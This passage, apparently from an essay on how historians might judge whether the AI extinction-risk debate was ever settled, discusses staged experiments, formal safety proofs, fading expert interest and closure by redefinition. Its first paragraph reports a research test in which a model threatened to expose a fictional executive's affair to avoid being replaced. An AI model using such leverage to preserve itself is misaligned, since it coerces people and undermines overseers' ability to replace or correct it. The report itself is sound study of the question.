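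Historians will also have to separate near misses from tests that researchers staged. In one Anthropic experiment, a model threatened to reveal a fictional executive's affair to avoid being replaced. Willison (2026) quotes a member of the company's alignment team, who said the purpose was to have "results that are visceral enough to land with people", especially policymakers. The experiment is evidence of what the model would do in that setting and of how researchers tried to persuade governments.

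It might be possible to prove mathematically that an AI system is safe. Mathematicians can prove that a program will never take certain actions, provided that the computer and its surroundings behave as the proof assumes. But someone still has to choose which actions to forbid, and may not foresee which ones would be harmful. A proof about one design also would not stop other people from building a different one.

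Even a perfect proof that an AI design was safe might not show that the worried side had been wrong. If engineers found the design because they feared a catastrophe, it would be a precaution, like a levee against a flood. A historian could write that AI of this kind was safe, but to write that the danger had never existed, they would need evidence about systems built without such care.

Experts may instead lose interest. Cajal and Golgi had both died before electron microscopes showed the gaps between nerve cells in the 1950s. Researchers kept working on cold fusion long after most physicists had stopped paying attention. If papers on extinction dwindled, a historian of AI risk would have to ask whether researchers had solved the problem, run out of money or grown tired of it.

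A dispute can also fade because people turn to a different problem, which the sociologist Wiebe Bijker called closure by redefinition. When air-filled bicycle tyres appeared in 1888, their makers offered them as a cure for vibration. Racing cyclists did not mind vibration and laughed at the tyres until riders who used them began to win. The argument about comfort then stopped mattering, since everyone wanted speed. Arguments about extinction could likewise give way to arguments about reliability, prices or jobs. A historian could date the change from journals and budgets, but would have to add that nobody had answered the old question.
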